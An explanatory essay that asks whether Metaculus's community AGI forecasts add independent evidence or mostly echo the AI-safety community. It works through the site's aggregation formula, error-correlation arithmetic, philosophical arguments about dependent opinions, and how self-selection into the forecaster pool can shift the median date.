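# Are community AGI forecasts independent evidence, or an echo of the people who make them?

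## What a community AGI forecast is

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a computer system that can do most of the intellectual work a person can do. Several websites collect forecasts of when AGI will arrive, though people disagree about what would count as AGI. The best known is Metaculus, founded by the physicist Anthony Aguirre and the astrophysicist Greg Laughlin. Anyone can open an account and enter a probability for a question about the future. Metaculus combines the answers into one figure and scores each forecaster's accuracy once the outcome is known.

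A community AGI forecast is that combined figure for a question about when AGI will arrive. It is usually reported as the community median, the date by which the crowd collectively gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving. The people who have answered a given question are its forecaster pool, a much smaller group than everyone with an account. Journalists, researchers and policymakers like to quote the median because it is public, current, and made by people who track their accuracy, at least on other questions.

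### From sliders to a date

A forecaster on Metaculus doesn't type in a year. They draw a curve over all the possible dates, and Metaculus' *FAQ* describes the controls: a square slider moves the peak of the curve, and round sliders change its shape. The area under the curve between two dates is the probability that AGI arrives between them. Someone who thinks AGI will come either within three years or not for decades can add a second hump and decide how much of the probability goes to each. A question can also leave the far end of its scale open, so that a person who expects AGI never to come has somewhere to put that belief. Under the graph a table lists the forecaster's own median and quartiles next to the community's. (Metaculus hides the community's figures for a while after a question opens, but the main AGI questions date from 2020 and their hidden period is long over.)

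To combine the curves, Metaculus keeps only the latest forecast from each person and leaves out bots. It numbers the forecasts from the oldest, n = 1, to the newest, and weights each in proportion to e^√n, so that newer forecasts count for more. On a yes-or-no question, the community figure is the weighted median of the individual probabilities. On a date question, Metaculus averages the whole curves using the same weights, and the community median is the date that splits the averaged curve's probability in half. This date can differ from the middle forecaster's best guess, which is how people often read it.

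Here is an invented pool of five forecasts, oldest first. Each row gives one person's probability that AGI will arrive by the end of the year shown.

| Forecaster | Weight | By 2030 | By 2032 | By 2034 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana (oldest) | 9.3% | 10% | 16% | 20% |
| Ben | 14.1% | 20% | 28% | 36% |
| Chloe | 19.3% | 30% | 40% | 50% |
| Dev | 25.3% | 45% | 57% | 65% |
| Eli (newest) | 32.0% | 60% | 70% | 78% |
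| Weighted average | | 40% | 50% | 58% |
| Plain average | | 33% | 42% | 50% |

The weighted average reaches 50% at the end of 2032, so that is the community median. Without the weights, it would be the end of 2034. Suppose Ana then presses the button that reaffirms her old forecast. Hers becomes the newest of the five and takes the 32% weight, everyone else drops a place, and the community median jumps to 2035, even though nobody has learned anything or changed their mind.

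In a pool of 1,900 people, one returning sceptic would not noticeably change the community figure. But the formula favours recent forecasts more heavily than it appears to. With 1,900 standing forecasts, the newest 60 or so carry half the total weight, and the newest 200 carry about nine tenths. This is consistent with Metaculus's rule of thumb that a substantial change in the community figure requires roughly the square root of the number of forecasters to enter or update a forecast, which is about 44 people for this pool.

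Giving recent forecasts more weight is reasonable, because a forecast from 2021 contains no news from 2026. Metaculus also withdraws forecasts automatically, by default after a tenth of the question's lifetime. The AGI questions run from 2020 to about 2200, so that takes eighteen years, and the recency weights do nearly all the discounting of old forecasts. The sentence "1,900 forecasters expect AGI in 2030" is therefore misleading even when both numbers are right. The date mostly reflects the forecasts of a couple of hundred people who happened to visit the page recently, and whatever prompted them to visit may also have shaped what they entered.

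### The two questions

Two Metaculus questions supply most of the AGI dates in circulation. The easier one, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* (Anthony, 2020), requires a single system that can, among other things, do the mathematics section of the SAT (the American college entrance exam), explore all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, and explain how it does these tasks. The harder one, *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* (Metaculus, 2020), requires, among other things, that a single system reliably pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, in which knowledgeable judges try to tell the machine from a person by exchanging text, images and audio with it.

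On 26 October 2026 Metaculus listed these values:

| Question | Community median | Middle half of the probability | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakly general AI | 3 September 2027 | 23 September 2026 to 1 November 2029 | about 1,800 |
| General AI | 8 November 2030 | 26 March 2028 to October 2036 | about 1,900 |

The third column is the interquartile range. The crowd puts a quarter of its probability before the first date and a quarter after the second. Since it comes from the averaged curve, it mixes two things: how unsure each forecaster is, and how much they disagree with each other. A narrow range would therefore require a pool of people who are individually confident and also agree. For general AI the range runs to more than eight years, and a quarter of the probability lies later still, which is a lot of doubt to lose when someone quotes "November 2030" on its own. (The date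 also moves. A year earlier it was June 2033.)

On the day of the listing, the lower quartile for weakly general AI was already a month in the past. A date question resolves to the day a system first met the criteria, even if the moderators rule on it much later, so a forecaster can reasonably believe that an existing system already qualifies and is awaiting a ruling. Forecasts that nobody has revised may also add a little to the early part of the curve, though the recency weighting gives them little influence.

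The choice of question also changes the median by three years. Two reports of the same page on the same day could give the Metaculus forecast for AGI as 2027 and 2030, and both would be accurate.

On Metaculus, each person has one current forecast, and only its age affects its weight. People often call the site a prediction market, but in a market, traders buy and sell shares in an outcome with real or play money, and the price serves as the forecast. A confident trader can therefore stake more on a view than a hesitant one. The prediction market Manifold has a question, *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?*, that mirrors the Metaculus AGI question and resolves by the same criteria. Manifold also hosts AGI markets with looser definitions. *Forecasting AGI*, an Alignment Forum essay that compares the two sites, suggests that different criteria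 could explain why their predictions differ.

### Trust without a score

Metaculus can score a forecast only when the question resolves, and neither AGI question has. They are scheduled to resolve on 1 January 2200 and 24 December 2199. They will close early if someone builds the system first, but until then careful forecasters score no better on them than careless ones. Some related questions have resolved, such as whether OpenAI would claim that GPT-5 was AGI within 30 days of releasing it (it did not). That question tested whether forecasters could predict what one company would say over one month, which is weak evidence about whether they can predict when AGI will arrive.

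Trust in the AGI median therefore has to rest on indirect evidence, mainly the platform's record on other questions. The usual measure is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25. Metaculus reports a community score of 0.108 for questions that resolved in 2021. *Exploring Metaculus community predictions*, an older analysis on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives 0.127 for all the questions in its data. Those are good scores, and a crowd that guessed at random or repeated whatever was fashionable would be unlikely to get them.

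The site's track record probably carries over to AGI to some extent, since it shows that the method works and that many people on the site understand probability. But the record includes only resolved questions, so it is weighted towards those with short horizons, where forecasters find out they were wrong and adjust. The AGI questions have been open for six years and have not yet given forecasters that feedback. Forecasters can also start from past results when they predict an election or a rocket launch, but there are no past arrivals of AGI to count.

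The other indirect ground is the general argument for crowds. People know different things and err in different directions, so combining their forecasts pools their knowledge and tends to cancel their errors. Metaculus makes this argument in its FAQ, with the condition "provided the whole group is not biased in the same way". That condition is a minor caveat for most questions, but the dispute over AGI forecasts is about whether it holds. A good record on elections and rocket launches can't show that it does, because AGI is a different question with a different pool of forecasters.

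### What people take the median to be

The Decoder, a news site about AI, is a fair example of press coverage. It reported that "the online forecasting community Metaculus" predicted a weak human-like AI in January 2026. It told readers that the platform is open to anyone and didn't suggest that the forecasters are AI experts. The word "predicts" can mislead, though, because the date was a median, which leaves half the probability for later dates. The question was still open that October. That doesn't refute the forecast, but a reader who took "predicts January 2026" at face value would conclude that the crowd had been wrong.

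Other writers have gone further and treated the median as expert opinion. A thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Metaculus is not an aggregator of expert predictions*, discusses an article that said experts, on the whole, think human-level AI is likely to arrive in their lifetime, and listed Metaculus among its evidence. A commenter objected that Metaculus accepts predictions from anybody. The article's author agreed that it would be wrong to call them expert predictions, promised to change the text, and proposed a footnote saying that most Metaculus forecasters are not domain experts but that the platform's record compares favourably with that of many AI experts and superforecasters (people selected for excellent results in earlier forecasting tournaments). The commenter replied that readers who had never heard of Metaculus would still be misled unless the body of the article explained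 who was forecasting.

The commenter has the better of this. The author's defence may be perfectly true, but it describes a different credential. Being good at forecasting in general and knowing a lot about AI are both reasons to listen to someone, and they fail in different ways. A reader who finds the Metaculus median in a list next to surveys of AI researchers, all under the word "experts", will count it as one more group of specialists agreeing with the others. (Real specialists don't supply a tidy date either. The same commenter noted that in a 2023 survey by the research group AI Impacts, AI researchers put a 50% chance of full automation of labour at 2116, 69 years later than their date for "high-level machine intelligence".)

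Research bodies can also blur the distinction between experts and other forecasters. Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, reviewed published AGI timelines and described the judgement-based ones as forecasts by "(teams of) experts". The one its team rated best came from Samotsvety, a group known for forecasting rather than for building AI systems. The label is defensible for Samotsvety, a small team with a reputation to protect, but it would be much harder to defend for an open pool. Metaculus distinguishes its community from the Pro Forecasters it employs, who normally need a year's experience, at least 75 resolved questions and high scores on its leaderboards. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a July 2026 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, shows the Pro Forecasters well ahead of the community on a common scale. The AGI medians come from the community, which anyone with an account can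 join.

Critics argue that the people who care enough about AGI to forecast its date come largely from the AI-safety community, the loose network of researchers, writers and funders who work on preventing advanced AI from causing a catastrophe, or from among its readers. That community already publishes its views on when AGI will come in essays, interviews and reports. If the forecasters have read the same essays, know one another and can see the Metaculus median before they answer, then someone who hears the community's views and later looks up that median may have heard one opinion twice. Defenders reply that the forecasters are informed, that they are scored on their accuracy, and that nobody has a better estimate. A reader outside these circles who wants to know how much to trust the date has to judge whether the median adds any information to the AI-safety community's own statements.

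## What independence means and what correlation costs

Someone who asks whether the Metaculus median is independent evidence could be asking about three different relationships, and the answers can differ.

The accuracy of a crowd forecast depends partly on whether the forecasters reason separately. If they do, their mistakes tend to cancel and 1,800 forecasts are far better than one, but if they all copy one person, the crowd is only as accurate as that person.

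Another kind of independence is between the platform and the AI-safety community. Metaculus lists effective altruism (a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources and has long worried about AI) among its main subjects. Its co-founder Anthony Aguirre also co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI safety. But Aguirre doesn't make the forecasters' predictions. Such ties also don't determine who forecasts, since a platform run by insiders could attract many sceptics, and one without these ties could still get all its AGI forecasters from one mailing list.

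The last is between the median and whatever the reader has already read, so it varies from reader to reader. A civil servant who has never followed the AGI debate learns something from the median even if the pool perfectly echoes the AI-safety community, because that community's view is new to them. But someone whose newsletter takes its AGI date from Metaculus learns nothing more by looking up the median, however independent the forecasters are. Zach Barnett's *Belief Dependence* quotes with approval the philosopher Adam Elga's rule that a further opinion should move a person only so far as it is independent of "opinions one has already taken into account".

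### Independence given the truth

Independence here has to allow one person's opinion to tell us something about another's, because the opinions of good forecasters do. Barnett imagines two students, Beth and Chad, who each get five out of every six logic questions right. Even if they have never met, they must agree on at least two-thirds of the questions, so Beth's answer is a good guide to Chad's. They agree because both are good at logic, which is no reason to discount either one.

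Independence has to be judged with the truth held fixed. Suppose the correct answer is yes. If learning that Beth said yes doesn't change the probability that Chad said yes, and the same holds when the correct answer is no, then their answers are independent given the truth. For a reader who started at 50%, Beth's yes raises the odds to 5 to 1, or 83%. If Chad's answer is independent of hers in this sense, his yes multiplies the odds by five again, to 25 to 1, or 96%. If he copied Beth, the reader should stay at 83%.

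A forecaster's error is the forecast date minus the actual date. The error correlation, ρ, measures how strongly two forecasters' errors tend to go in the same direction. It ranges here from 0, where knowing one error doesn't help predict the other, to 1, where the two errors rise and fall together exactly. AGI will arrive only once, so nobody can calculate ρ by comparing two forecasters' errors, say Ana's and Ben's, over many arrivals. Instead, ρ describes how a reader should expect their errors to be related before the actual date is known. If ρ is 0.4 and the reader learned that Ana's date was ten years too early, the reader should expect Ben's to be about four years too early.

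### Good evidence and shared mistakes

Real forecasters share influences other than the truth. In *Independent Opinions?*, Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013) imagine a trial in which sunny weather makes jurors lenient. Someone who already knows that the defendant is innocent can still infer from one juror's "innocent" vote that the sun is probably out, and so that the next juror will probably vote the same way. This happens even if the jurors never speak to each other, because the weather is a common cause, meaning something that affects several opinions at once.

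Dietrich and Spiekermann distinguish four kinds of independence by what one holds fixed: nothing, the truth, the common causes, or the truth and the common causes together. Holding nothing fixed gives the definition that Beth and Chad failed. Holding only the truth fixed gives the version behind the most famous argument for crowds, the jury theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. If each voter is more likely to be right than wrong, and the votes are independent given the truth, then the chance that the majority is right approaches certainty as the group grows. But that version of independence usually needs the truth to be the only common cause, which Dietrich and Spiekermann think is rare. Holding the common causes fixed as well makes independence much easier to defend, so long as the voters don't influence each other directly. (It also requires that the opinions don't help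 to bring about the outcome, as when predictions of a bank run start one. AGI forecasts may not be wholly innocent of this, if early dates draw money into AI.)

The common cause that matters most for forecasting is evidence. Dietrich and List (2004) pointed out in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* that the members of many expert panels all work from the same body of evidence. This is usually good, because a panel should take the evidence into account, but evidence can mislead. Dietrich and Spiekermann give the example of a team of doctors who rely on a pregnancy test that gives a rare false negative. Even if every doctor reasons well, they will probably all be wrong, and consulting a hundred more doctors about the same test result won't help.

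The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) calls a problem easy if the evidence and circumstances push people towards the truth, and hard if they push people away from it. Suppose that each person is right 60% of the time on easy problems and 40% of the time on hard ones, and that 80% of problems are easy. Each person is then right 56% of the time overall. A very large crowd, voting by majority, gets nearly all the easy problems right and nearly all the hard ones wrong, so it is right about 80% of the time. Adding more people can't raise its accuracy above 80%, because the majority would still be wrong on the hard problems.

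When forecasters rely on the same evidence, it is hard to tell whether they agree because the evidence is good or because they all made the same mistake. Suppose AGI forecasters all extend the same published trend in AI capabilities. They will all be about right if the trend continues and all wrong in the same direction if it bends, but beforehand their agreement looks the same in either case. Readers need to know how likely the evidence was to mislead, and they can't learn that by counting the people who found it convincing.

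### The arithmetic of a shared error

The simplest model splits each forecaster's error into a part that everyone shares and a private part that is independent of everyone else's. Here σ² is the variance of one forecaster's error (the average squared size of the miss), and ρ is the fraction of σ² that comes from the shared part. Metaculus's condition for trusting a crowd is that the group not be "biased in the same way", which means that the shared part must be small.

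How much does averaging n such forecasts help? The variance of a sum is the sum of the individual variances plus the covariance of every ordered pair. There are n individual variances, each equal to σ², and n(n − 1) ordered pairs, each with covariance ρσ². Dividing the sum by n to get the average divides the variance by n²:

variance of the average = [nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ²] / n² = σ²[1 + (n − 1)ρ] / n

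If ρ is 0, this is σ²/n, the textbook result for independent errors. The effective number of forecasters is the number of fully independent people whose average would be just as precise. Calling it m and setting σ²/m equal to the expression above gives:

m = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

The table applies this to three crowd sizes. The last column uses a standard deviation of ten years for a single forecaster's error.

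| Error correlation ρ | 20 people are worth | 200 are worth | 1,800 are worth | Ceiling, 1/ρ | Standard deviation of the 1,800's average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 200 | 1,800 | none | 3 months |
| 0.01 | 16.8 | 66.9 | 94.8 | 100 | 1.0 years |
| 0.05 | 10.3 | 18.3 | 19.8 | 20 | 2.2 years |
| 0.1 | 6.9 | 9.6 | 10.0 | 10 | 3.2 years |
| 0.2 | 4.2 | 4.9 | 5.0 | 5 | 4.5 years |
| 0.4 | 2.3 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 6.3 years |

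Very small correlations do most of the damage. At ρ = 0.05, learning that Ana was ten years too early would lead a reader to expect Ben to be six months too early, which nobody would notice in practice. Yet it cuts 1,800 forecasters to about 20. The table also makes the heavy weight that Metaculus gives to its newest 200 or so forecasts look less worrying. At ρ = 0.1, a crowd of 200 is worth 9.6 independent people and a crowd of 1,800 is worth 10.0, so concentrating the weight costs little precision. (It can still move the date, if the recent visitors differ from everyone else.)

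As n grows, the effective number approaches 1/ρ but never exceeds it. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, analysed such limits for normally distributed errors and described the upper bounds as "remarkably low". According to *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, they calculated how much uncertainty remains after consulting a group of equally correlated experts, then found how many independent experts would leave the same amount. Morrison and Schmittlein (1991), in *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have*, explained geometrically why another correlated expert usually adds very little, a result they still called surprising.

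When everyone is equally accurate and equally correlated with everyone else, the plain average is already the best available, so cleverer averaging can't raise the ceiling. Adding a person whose errors are unrelated to the group's can. At ρ = 0.4, the 1,800 forecasters are worth 2.5 independent ones, and a million more recruits like them would leave that figure at 2.5. One equally accurate outsider with unrelated errors would raise it to 3.5 if the aggregate gave that person the right weight, but on Metaculus the outsider would be just one forecaster among 1,801.

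Using a median doesn't remove a shared error either. A median resists stray answers better than an average does. If five people forecast 2036, 2039, 2040, 2041 and 2090, the median is 2040, and it would still be 2040 if the last person had said 2045. But if a shared error makes all five dates five years too early, the median is also five years too early. The same happens when Metaculus combines date forecasts, because shifting every forecaster's curve five years earlier shifts the averaged curve, and its halfway point, by the same amount.

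### What a realistic correlation might be

Nobody has measured ρ for AGI dates, and resolved questions give only a rough idea of it. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports a test in which three older AI models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) gave probabilities for 568 resolved yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. The average error correlation between pairs of models was 0.77, so together they were equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters. For human crowds, Spiro cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 from earlier research. If that range applied to the AGI pool, the pool would be equivalent to between three and ten independent people.

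For these figures, Spiro defines an error as the forecast probability minus the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. By this measure, two people who each give heads a 50% chance on every toss of a fair coin have perfectly correlated errors, even though neither has made a mistake. Both are 0.5 too high whenever the coin lands tails and 0.5 too low whenever it lands heads. Some of any error correlation therefore comes from the unpredictability of the world, which affects all forecasters.

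AGI forecasts have the same feature. A war that stopped chip production for five years would make nearly every current forecast too early, including those of people who have never heard of each other. That possibility is a reason to be less certain of all AGI dates, but not to trust Metaculus less than, for example, a survey of economists, who wouldn't have foreseen the war either. A shared error supports the echo argument only if people outside the AI-safety community are less likely to make it.

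A crowd with a high ρ can still be accurate. Take a large crowd whose members each miss by about two years, with ρ = 0.8. It is equivalent to only 1.25 independent forecasters, and its average misses by about 1.8 years. A hundred independent forecasters who each miss by twenty years do slightly worse, because their average misses by about two years. Correlation limits how much a crowd improves on one of its members, so to judge the crowd's accuracy a reader also has to know how accurate the members are.

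### Does a follower's opinion count?

Philosophers have argued about the same problem. In *Experts*, Alvin Goldman (2001) asks how a novice should choose between experts who disagree, and whether to side with the majority. He imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. The followers are exactly as reliable as the guru because they hold the same opinions, but someone who has already heard the guru learns nothing from them.

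Goldman shows why with Bayes' rule. Let H be a claim such as "AGI will arrive by 2035". When a second person agrees with the guru about H, the reader should multiply the odds on H by this ratio:

P(second person agrees, given that the guru believes H and H is true) / P(second person agrees, given that the guru believes H and H is false)

For a blind follower, both probabilities are 1, so the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change. The ratio is also 1 for someone who adopts 80% of the guru's opinions but is equally likely to adopt true and false ones. Goldman calls such a person a non-discriminating reflector. A critic who accepts 90% of the guru's true claims and 45% of the false ones gives a ratio of 2, so the critic's agreement doubles the odds that a claim is true. This agreement is evidence even if the critic got the idea from the guru, because the critic would have been more likely to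 reject the claim if it were false.

Not knowing how experts are connected doesn't seem to justify treating them as independent and counting how many hold each view. John Pollock suggested something close to that approach to Goldman, who rejected it because people in one field very often take opinions, directly or indirectly, from some third expert or group. Goldman's objection seems right, and it applies with some force to AGI forecasting, a small field with a few much-discussed essays.

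In 2013 Jennifer Lackey argued that we never have to discount an opinion for being dependent, because it is enough to ask whether each person is thinking competently. Barnett presents her argument through a case in which Chad copies Beth's exam answer. If Chad used some judgement, perhaps by checking the answer or at least making sure that Beth is good at logic, then his agreement is some evidence that she is right. If he used none, he would have copied someone bad at logic just as readily. That makes him irrational and not Beth's equal, which is reason enough to ignore him.

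Barnett answers with a case in which millions of people tell male chickens from female by their strut, while a woman called Dawn goes by their head movements. Both methods are right 90% of the time, and nobody ever misapplies either. The millions judge a chicken male, and Dawn judges it female. A bystander who knows all this should think male and female equally likely, because the millions were bound to give the same answer and so count as one. Nobody copied anyone else, and everyone was rational. Lackey's test of competence can't explain why the numbers don't matter, but Barnett's can. Under Barnett's test, a second opinion adds nothing if someone who knew the first could have predicted the second with certainty.

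Barnett has the stronger argument, and for AGI the chicken example matters more than the guru example. Forecasters who had never met would still be in the position of the millions if they all applied the same method to the same trend. Friends who argue a lot and use different methods might be much more independent, though critics of the median tend to stress that the forecasters know one another.

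Two more of Barnett's cases apply to Metaculus. In one, Dawn answers a logic question by asking three reliable friends, who work separately, and going with the majority. She may well be more accurate than any of them, but her answer adds nothing for someone who has already heard theirs. Likewise, a forecaster who enters the current community median could earn good scores without contributing any information. In the other case, Chad rolls a die and copies Beth's answer unless he rolls a six, in which case he writes the opposite. His answers differ from hers one time in six, but only at random. So a spread of dates among forecasters doesn't prove that they thought for themselves, since some of it could come from people who took a number from somewhere and changed it slightly.

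### Twenty readers of one essay

Suppose an essay argues that AGI will arrive by 2035, and that essays of its kind turn out right 60% of the time. Twenty people read it and all forecast AGI by 2035.

If the twenty forecasters copied their estimate from the essay, a reader who already knows the essay should stay at 60%. A reader who doesn't know it should move to 60% after hearing the first forecast and not update on the other nineteen.

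Now suppose that each of the twenty checked the essay. If it is wrong, each checker has a 30% chance of finding the flaw, independently of the others. If it is right, nobody objects. The chance that all twenty miss a flaw is 0.7 to the power of 20, or about one in 1,250, so their unanimous agreement should raise the reader's confidence that the essay is right from 60% to 99.9%.

That is far too optimistic, because it assumes that the checkers can see every flaw. If half of the wrong essays instead rest on a false assumption that all twenty checkers share and would not think to question, their agreement raises the reader's confidence to only 75%. The first five checkers provide most of the gain, bringing it to 72%, and adding a thousand to the twenty would still leave it at 75%. Checking is much more useful than copying, but additional checkers with the same background soon find few new mistakes.

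The example also assumes that the reader would have heard from anyone who found a flaw. If readers who thought the essay was nonsense never opened a Metaculus account, twenty endorsements could be all we see from a hundred readings. Some checking also adds no evidence. Barnett points out that if Chad always double-checks Beth's answer but is known never to change it, his agreement is worth no more than a blind copy. It is therefore useful to know how many competent people read an influential essay closely and arrived at a different date.

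### The echo argument in steps

The argument that the median mostly repeats the AI-safety community's view can be reconstructed as four premises and a conclusion.

1. The forecaster pool comes largely from one community.
   - Reply: people can belong to the same community and still disagree widely about when AGI will come, and scoring also attracts people who care more about forecasting than about AI.
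2. Its members see the community median and move towards it.
   - Reply: a sensible forecaster should give some weight to a well-informed crowd, and those who then adjust for what they know themselves still add information.
3. They take their dates from the same essays.
   - Reply: an essay can be widely read because its evidence is good, and readers who test its reasoning add something that copyists don't.
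4. So their errors are shared.
   - Reply: shared opinions aren't the same as shared errors, and much of the error in any AGI date comes from events that no source could have foreseen.
5. So the median deserves little weight beyond that community's word.
   - Reply: a reader who hasn't already absorbed the community's view gets an up-to-date summary of it from the median, with the disagreement and doubt included.

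Only one of the first three premises may need to be true, since each describes a way forecasters could come to share errors, and a little correlation is enough to reduce the crowd's effective size. Evidence that forecasters ignore the median, for example, would rule out one source of shared error but not the others. Even if all three premises were false, forecasters could still share errors, as the chicken case shows.

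The fourth premise also isn't enough to establish the conclusion. If ρ were 0.1, the pool would be equivalent to ten independent forecasters, and ten well-informed people who disagree for their own reasons are worth listening to. A low effective number doesn't by itself show that the median adds nothing to the community's published statements, because those statements have shared errors too. The median would add nothing only if its errors were largely the same as those in the statements the reader has already heard.

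Most of the available evidence concerns the first three premises, because it is much easier to find out who the forecasters are and what they read than whether they are wrong in the same way. Testing the fourth premise directly requires looking at related questions that have already resolved.

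## Who forecasts AGI, and does the makeup of the pool shift the date?

The echo argument assumes that the people who forecast AGI come largely from the AI-safety community. Metaculus shows how many people have answered each AGI question but not who they are, so the evidence for this assumption is circumstantial. The founders' and funders' ties to that community are the easiest to document, but these people don't enter the forecasts, so it is more useful to know where Metaculus finds its users.

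### Founders, funders and contests

Anthony Aguirre, the co-founder with ties to the Future of Life Institute, also seems to have written the question on weakly general AI, since its author is an account named Anthony. Whoever writes a question's criteria has some influence on the forecast date, but any user can propose a question, and moderators appointed by Metaculus choose which ones to publish. Besides artificial intelligence and effective altruism, the moderators give priority to science, technology, health and geopolitics, which presumably attract many people who have never thought about AI safety.

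A large share of Metaculus's documented funding came on the recommendation of Open Philanthropy (now called Coefficient Giving), a grant-maker with close ties to effective altruism. Good Ventures' *Metaculus — Platform Development* (2022) records a grant of $5.5 million in May 2022. Open Philanthropy hoped the grant would give it, its grantees and others better tools for planning in areas "such as mitigating extreme risks from AI". Good Ventures' entries for *Metaculus — Platform Development (2023)* and *Metaculus — Platform Development (2024)* add $3 million and $2.75 million, for a total of $11.25 million. The grants are good evidence that people who worry about AI want to use the forecasts, but weak evidence that those people make them. A funder who plans around a forecast also has good reason to want it to be accurate.

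Recruitment matters more. Metaculus staff advertise on the Effective Altruism Forum and on LessWrong, the main discussion site of the rationalists, a community that values explicit reasoning about probabilities and has long worried about AI. A staff member who posts as christian has used the Effective Altruism Forum to promote new features, a live forecasting event and jobs on an AI forecasting team. ChristianWilliams has announced tournaments on LessWrong, including one on Chinese AI chips to support research at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy.

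The biggest recruiting event is probably an annual contest on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander's blog, which has many rationalist readers. Astral Codex Ten's *Who Predicted 2022* (2023) reports that 508 people gave probabilities for 71 yes-or-no questions about 2022. Metaculus then became a partner and put the 2023 contest's 50 questions on its own site, according to its *ACX 2023 Prediction Contest* (2022). That contest drew about 3,300 entrants, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Who Predicted 2023* (2024), which is more people than have ever answered either AGI question. Not all of them entered through Metaculus, and nobody knows how many went on to forecast AGI. But the contest sent a blog's readers to a forecasting site, which is much better evidence of a shared pool than a grant is.

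The contest also attracted people from well outside these circles. The seven prize winners for 2022 included a data scientist at Amazon, a member of Oslo's city council and a manual labourer who had dropped out of high school. Alexander doesn't describe any of the seven as working on AI risk. LessWrong users did not significantly outperform the other entrants.

A few leading forecasters belong to both groups. Peter Wildeford, who came 20th, was then co-chief executive of the effective altruist organisation Rethink Priorities and one of the top forecasters on Metaculus. Zach Stein-Perlman, who came 8th, worked at AI Impacts. Eli Lifland, who writes about AI risk and forecasts with the Samotsvety group, has ranked tenth on a Metaculus leaderboard that heavily rewards answering many questions. We can't tell from these examples how common the overlap is, partly because Alexander chose which high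 scorers to describe.

### The missing survey

The largest gap in the evidence is that nobody has published a survey of the people who answered the AGI questions. Listing institutional ties, however many, can't substitute for one.

Metaculus has at least surveyed its users in general. On the Effective Altruism Forum, christian invited people to take the platform's "first user survey in nearly three years" and promised to share the findings. The results don't seem to have appeared. Advertising the survey there is also a small problem, because the sample will over-represent effective altruists relative to Metaculus users as a whole.

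About 150 Manifold users answered philosophical questions in an amateur survey, and plasmabloggin's *Survey Results Pt. 4* compares their answers with those of professional philosophers. One question was Newcomb's problem, in which a near-perfect predictor has put $1 million in a sealed box if it expected you to take only that box, and nothing if it expected you also to take a second box that visibly contains $1,000. Philosophers are split, with slightly more taking both boxes, while LessWrong users usually take only the sealed one. On Manifold, 129 people took only the sealed box, 13 took both and 11 were undecided. Asked what happens after death, nine respondents expected a superintelligence or other advanced technology to resurrect them, and eight expected heaven or hell.

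These are odd questions to ask about a forecasting site, but they are quite good at detecting what people have been reading. As evidence of rationalist influence on Manifold, the result is hard to dismiss. It is much less helpful for predicting what the same people think about AI. One respondent gave a 90% chance that everyone dies, with a median of eight years. Another ruled out a rogue superhuman intelligence for the next hundred years. (The respondents were also volunteers with the patience for a long philosophy questionnaire, and few of them need ever have traded on an AGI market.)

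Surveys of the neighbouring communities can show how many of their members forecast, but the question here is what share of forecasters belong to those communities. In a 2024 survey of LessWrong users, 28 of the 262 who answered the relevant question called themselves members of the forecasting community, and another 72 said "sorta". The highlights of Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Survey Results 2025* (2025), which had 5,975 respondents, do not cover the use of forecasting sites.

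The echo argument depends on what share of AGI forecasters are rationalists, and asking blog readers whether they forecast doesn't directly measure that, even if every answer is accurate. If 5% of 6,000 readers had answered the general AI question, they would be 300 of its roughly 1,900 forecasters, a minority that could hardly dominate the pool. At 25%, they would be 1,500, or most of the pool.

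Metaculus could easily check whether the makeup of its pool shifts the date. It could ask everyone who forecasts on the AGI questions whether they consider themselves part of the AI-safety, effective altruist or rationalist communities, then publish separate medians for those who say yes and those who say no. If the two medians were close, membership would affect the overall median much less than critics suppose.

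### How a pool selects itself

Without that survey, we can only reason about which way selection is likely to shift the median. A person's forecast affects the community median only if they join the site, choose the AGI question and keep their answer up to date. Each step can favour people who expect AGI soon.

People join Metaculus only if they have heard of it and like the idea of making numerical forecasts. Many of the people on the blogs and forums where Metaculus advertises have already read a lot about AI.

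Forecasters also choose which questions to answer. By default, Metaculus sorts questions by activity, so one with many new comments and forecasts rises to the top of the page. AGI questions get a lot of attention whenever a new model comes out. People who expect AGI in 2029 also have more reason to answer than people who expect it in 2090, because they expect to live to see their score. People who think the concept of AGI is confused will probably skip the question.

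The last step is updating. Metaculus gives more weight to recent forecasts, so a forecast left unchanged loses influence even if later evidence has supported it. Metaculus can notify users when the community forecast shifts or when someone comments, and each AI release gives people with early dates a reason to reconsider their forecasts. A sceptic who expects AGI in 2060 may reasonably think that one more model changes nothing, and so not update.

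Small differences in who takes part at each step multiply. In the invented example below, half of 20,000 well-informed people expect AGI early and half expect it late. The early group is twice as likely to open an account, twice as likely to answer the AGI question after joining, and three times as likely to have updated recently.

| Stage | Expect AGI early | Expect AGI late | Early share |
|---|---|---|---|
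| Could take part | 10,000 | 10,000 | 50% |
| Open an account | 1,000 | 500 | 67% |
| Answer the AGI question | 600 | 150 | 80% |
| Have updated recently | 180 | 15 | 92% |

Suppose each person in the early group gives AGI a 53% chance of arriving by the end of 2033 and a 74% chance by the end of 2038, while each person in the late group gives 14% and 26%. The average probability across all 20,000 people reaches 50% at the end of 2038. Across the 195 recent updaters, who would carry nearly all the weight under Metaculus's formula, it reaches 50% at the end of 2033. The date moves five years earlier without anyone copying another forecaster or changing their mind.

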